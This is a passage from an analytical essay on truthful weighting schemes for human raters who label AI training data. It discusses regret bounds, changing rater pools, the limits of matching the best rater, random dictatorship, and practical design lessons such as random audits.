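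The pool of raters must also stay the same. A small team of doctors on a one-year contract might satisfy this condition, but many rating jobs are less secure. Goreja (2025) reports that more than 200 contract workers who evaluated Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. WSU has no rule for raters who leave or arrive. The simplest solution is to restart with equal shares after each change. With a restart every 200 comparisons, the bound rises to 0.28 per comparison, which is above the useful limit.

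Infrequent updates cause a similar problem. If the platform verifies answers and changes the weights once a week, each week counts as one round, however many comparisons it contains. Over 20 weeks, WSU's bound for 50 raters is 0.88 per round. The bound would take almost five years to fall below 0.25.

### The best single rater as a standard

Matching the best rater is a sensible goal when one radiologist reads scans better than the rest of a team, but less sensible when raters know different things. Suppose a lawyer and a programmer are each always right in their own field and report 0.5 in the other's. With equal numbers of legal and programming questions, each has an average squared error of 0.125, while a learner that follows the right specialist on each question has zero error. Keeping separate weights for each subject would fix this but would slow learning. Scale AI does something similar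 when it uses contributors' skills and past work to decide which projects to offer them.

For questions of taste, the best rater may just be the most typical one. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer brief answers and 40 per cent prefer detailed ones, and the learner scores raters against the majority's choice. The best rater always chooses the brief answer. A learner with low regret therefore trains a model that always gives brief answers, and 40 per cent of users never get the detailed answers they prefer.

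Wojtowicz and colleagues study a different standard for such cases, random dictatorship, in which the designer picks a person at random and that person's preferences determine how the model behaves. They prove that this is strategyproof and that if everyone has the same preferences, the model follows those preferences. In the example, users who like detail would get their way 40 per cent of the time.

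A random dictatorship is like an expert algorithm whose shares never change. It doesn't need to observe outcomes, and it is truthful even for raters who want influence, because lying can't increase their share. But it can't learn which raters are better informed. If the designer let shares depend on agreement with the majority, a minority rater could vote with the majority on questions they didn't care about, then use their larger share on the questions they did.

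### Using the theorems as guidance

One argument for relying on the theorems is that a company unsure whether its raters are strategic gains some protection and loses little accuracy by choosing the truthful rule. WSU predicted football games as accurately as ordinary multiplicative weights. Several design lessons assume only that there is an outcome to score against and that raters want weight. Designers should use a proper loss, avoid pass marks and prizes for the top few, keep raters from influencing the outcome that determines their own score, and choose audits at random after the reports are in. These lessons apply even if the pool changes every week and no single rater is worth following. With a fixed pool, the regret bound also limits the average damage from raters who lie anyway.

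The main objection is that the theorems apply most clearly where human raters are least needed, because the company can train its model on verified answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preference data remains central to safety training and personalisation, even as models learn more from verifiable rewards. But many questions in those areas have no revealed outcome. A designer who uses the raters' consensus in place of an outcome may believe that the theorem guarantees honest opinions, when raters would instead have an incentive to predict the majority accurately.

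Another problem is that WSU gives raters little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. With 50 equally weighted raters and 10,000 rounds, a report 0.15 away from a rater's belief lowers that rater's expected share by only about 0.04 per cent of its value. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, some annotators' ratings varied by more than 15 points out of 100, even though the annotators had no motive to lie.

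The objection about verified answers is weaker when checking is possible but expensive. A hospital might be able to have specialists review only 1,000 of 10,000 medical comparisons. It would still need ordinary raters for the rest, random audits would give those raters a reason to be honest, and WSU's bound of 0.125 would be meaningful. For questions of taste or value, adaptive weights have no comparable justification, and fixed equal weights are the safer choice.
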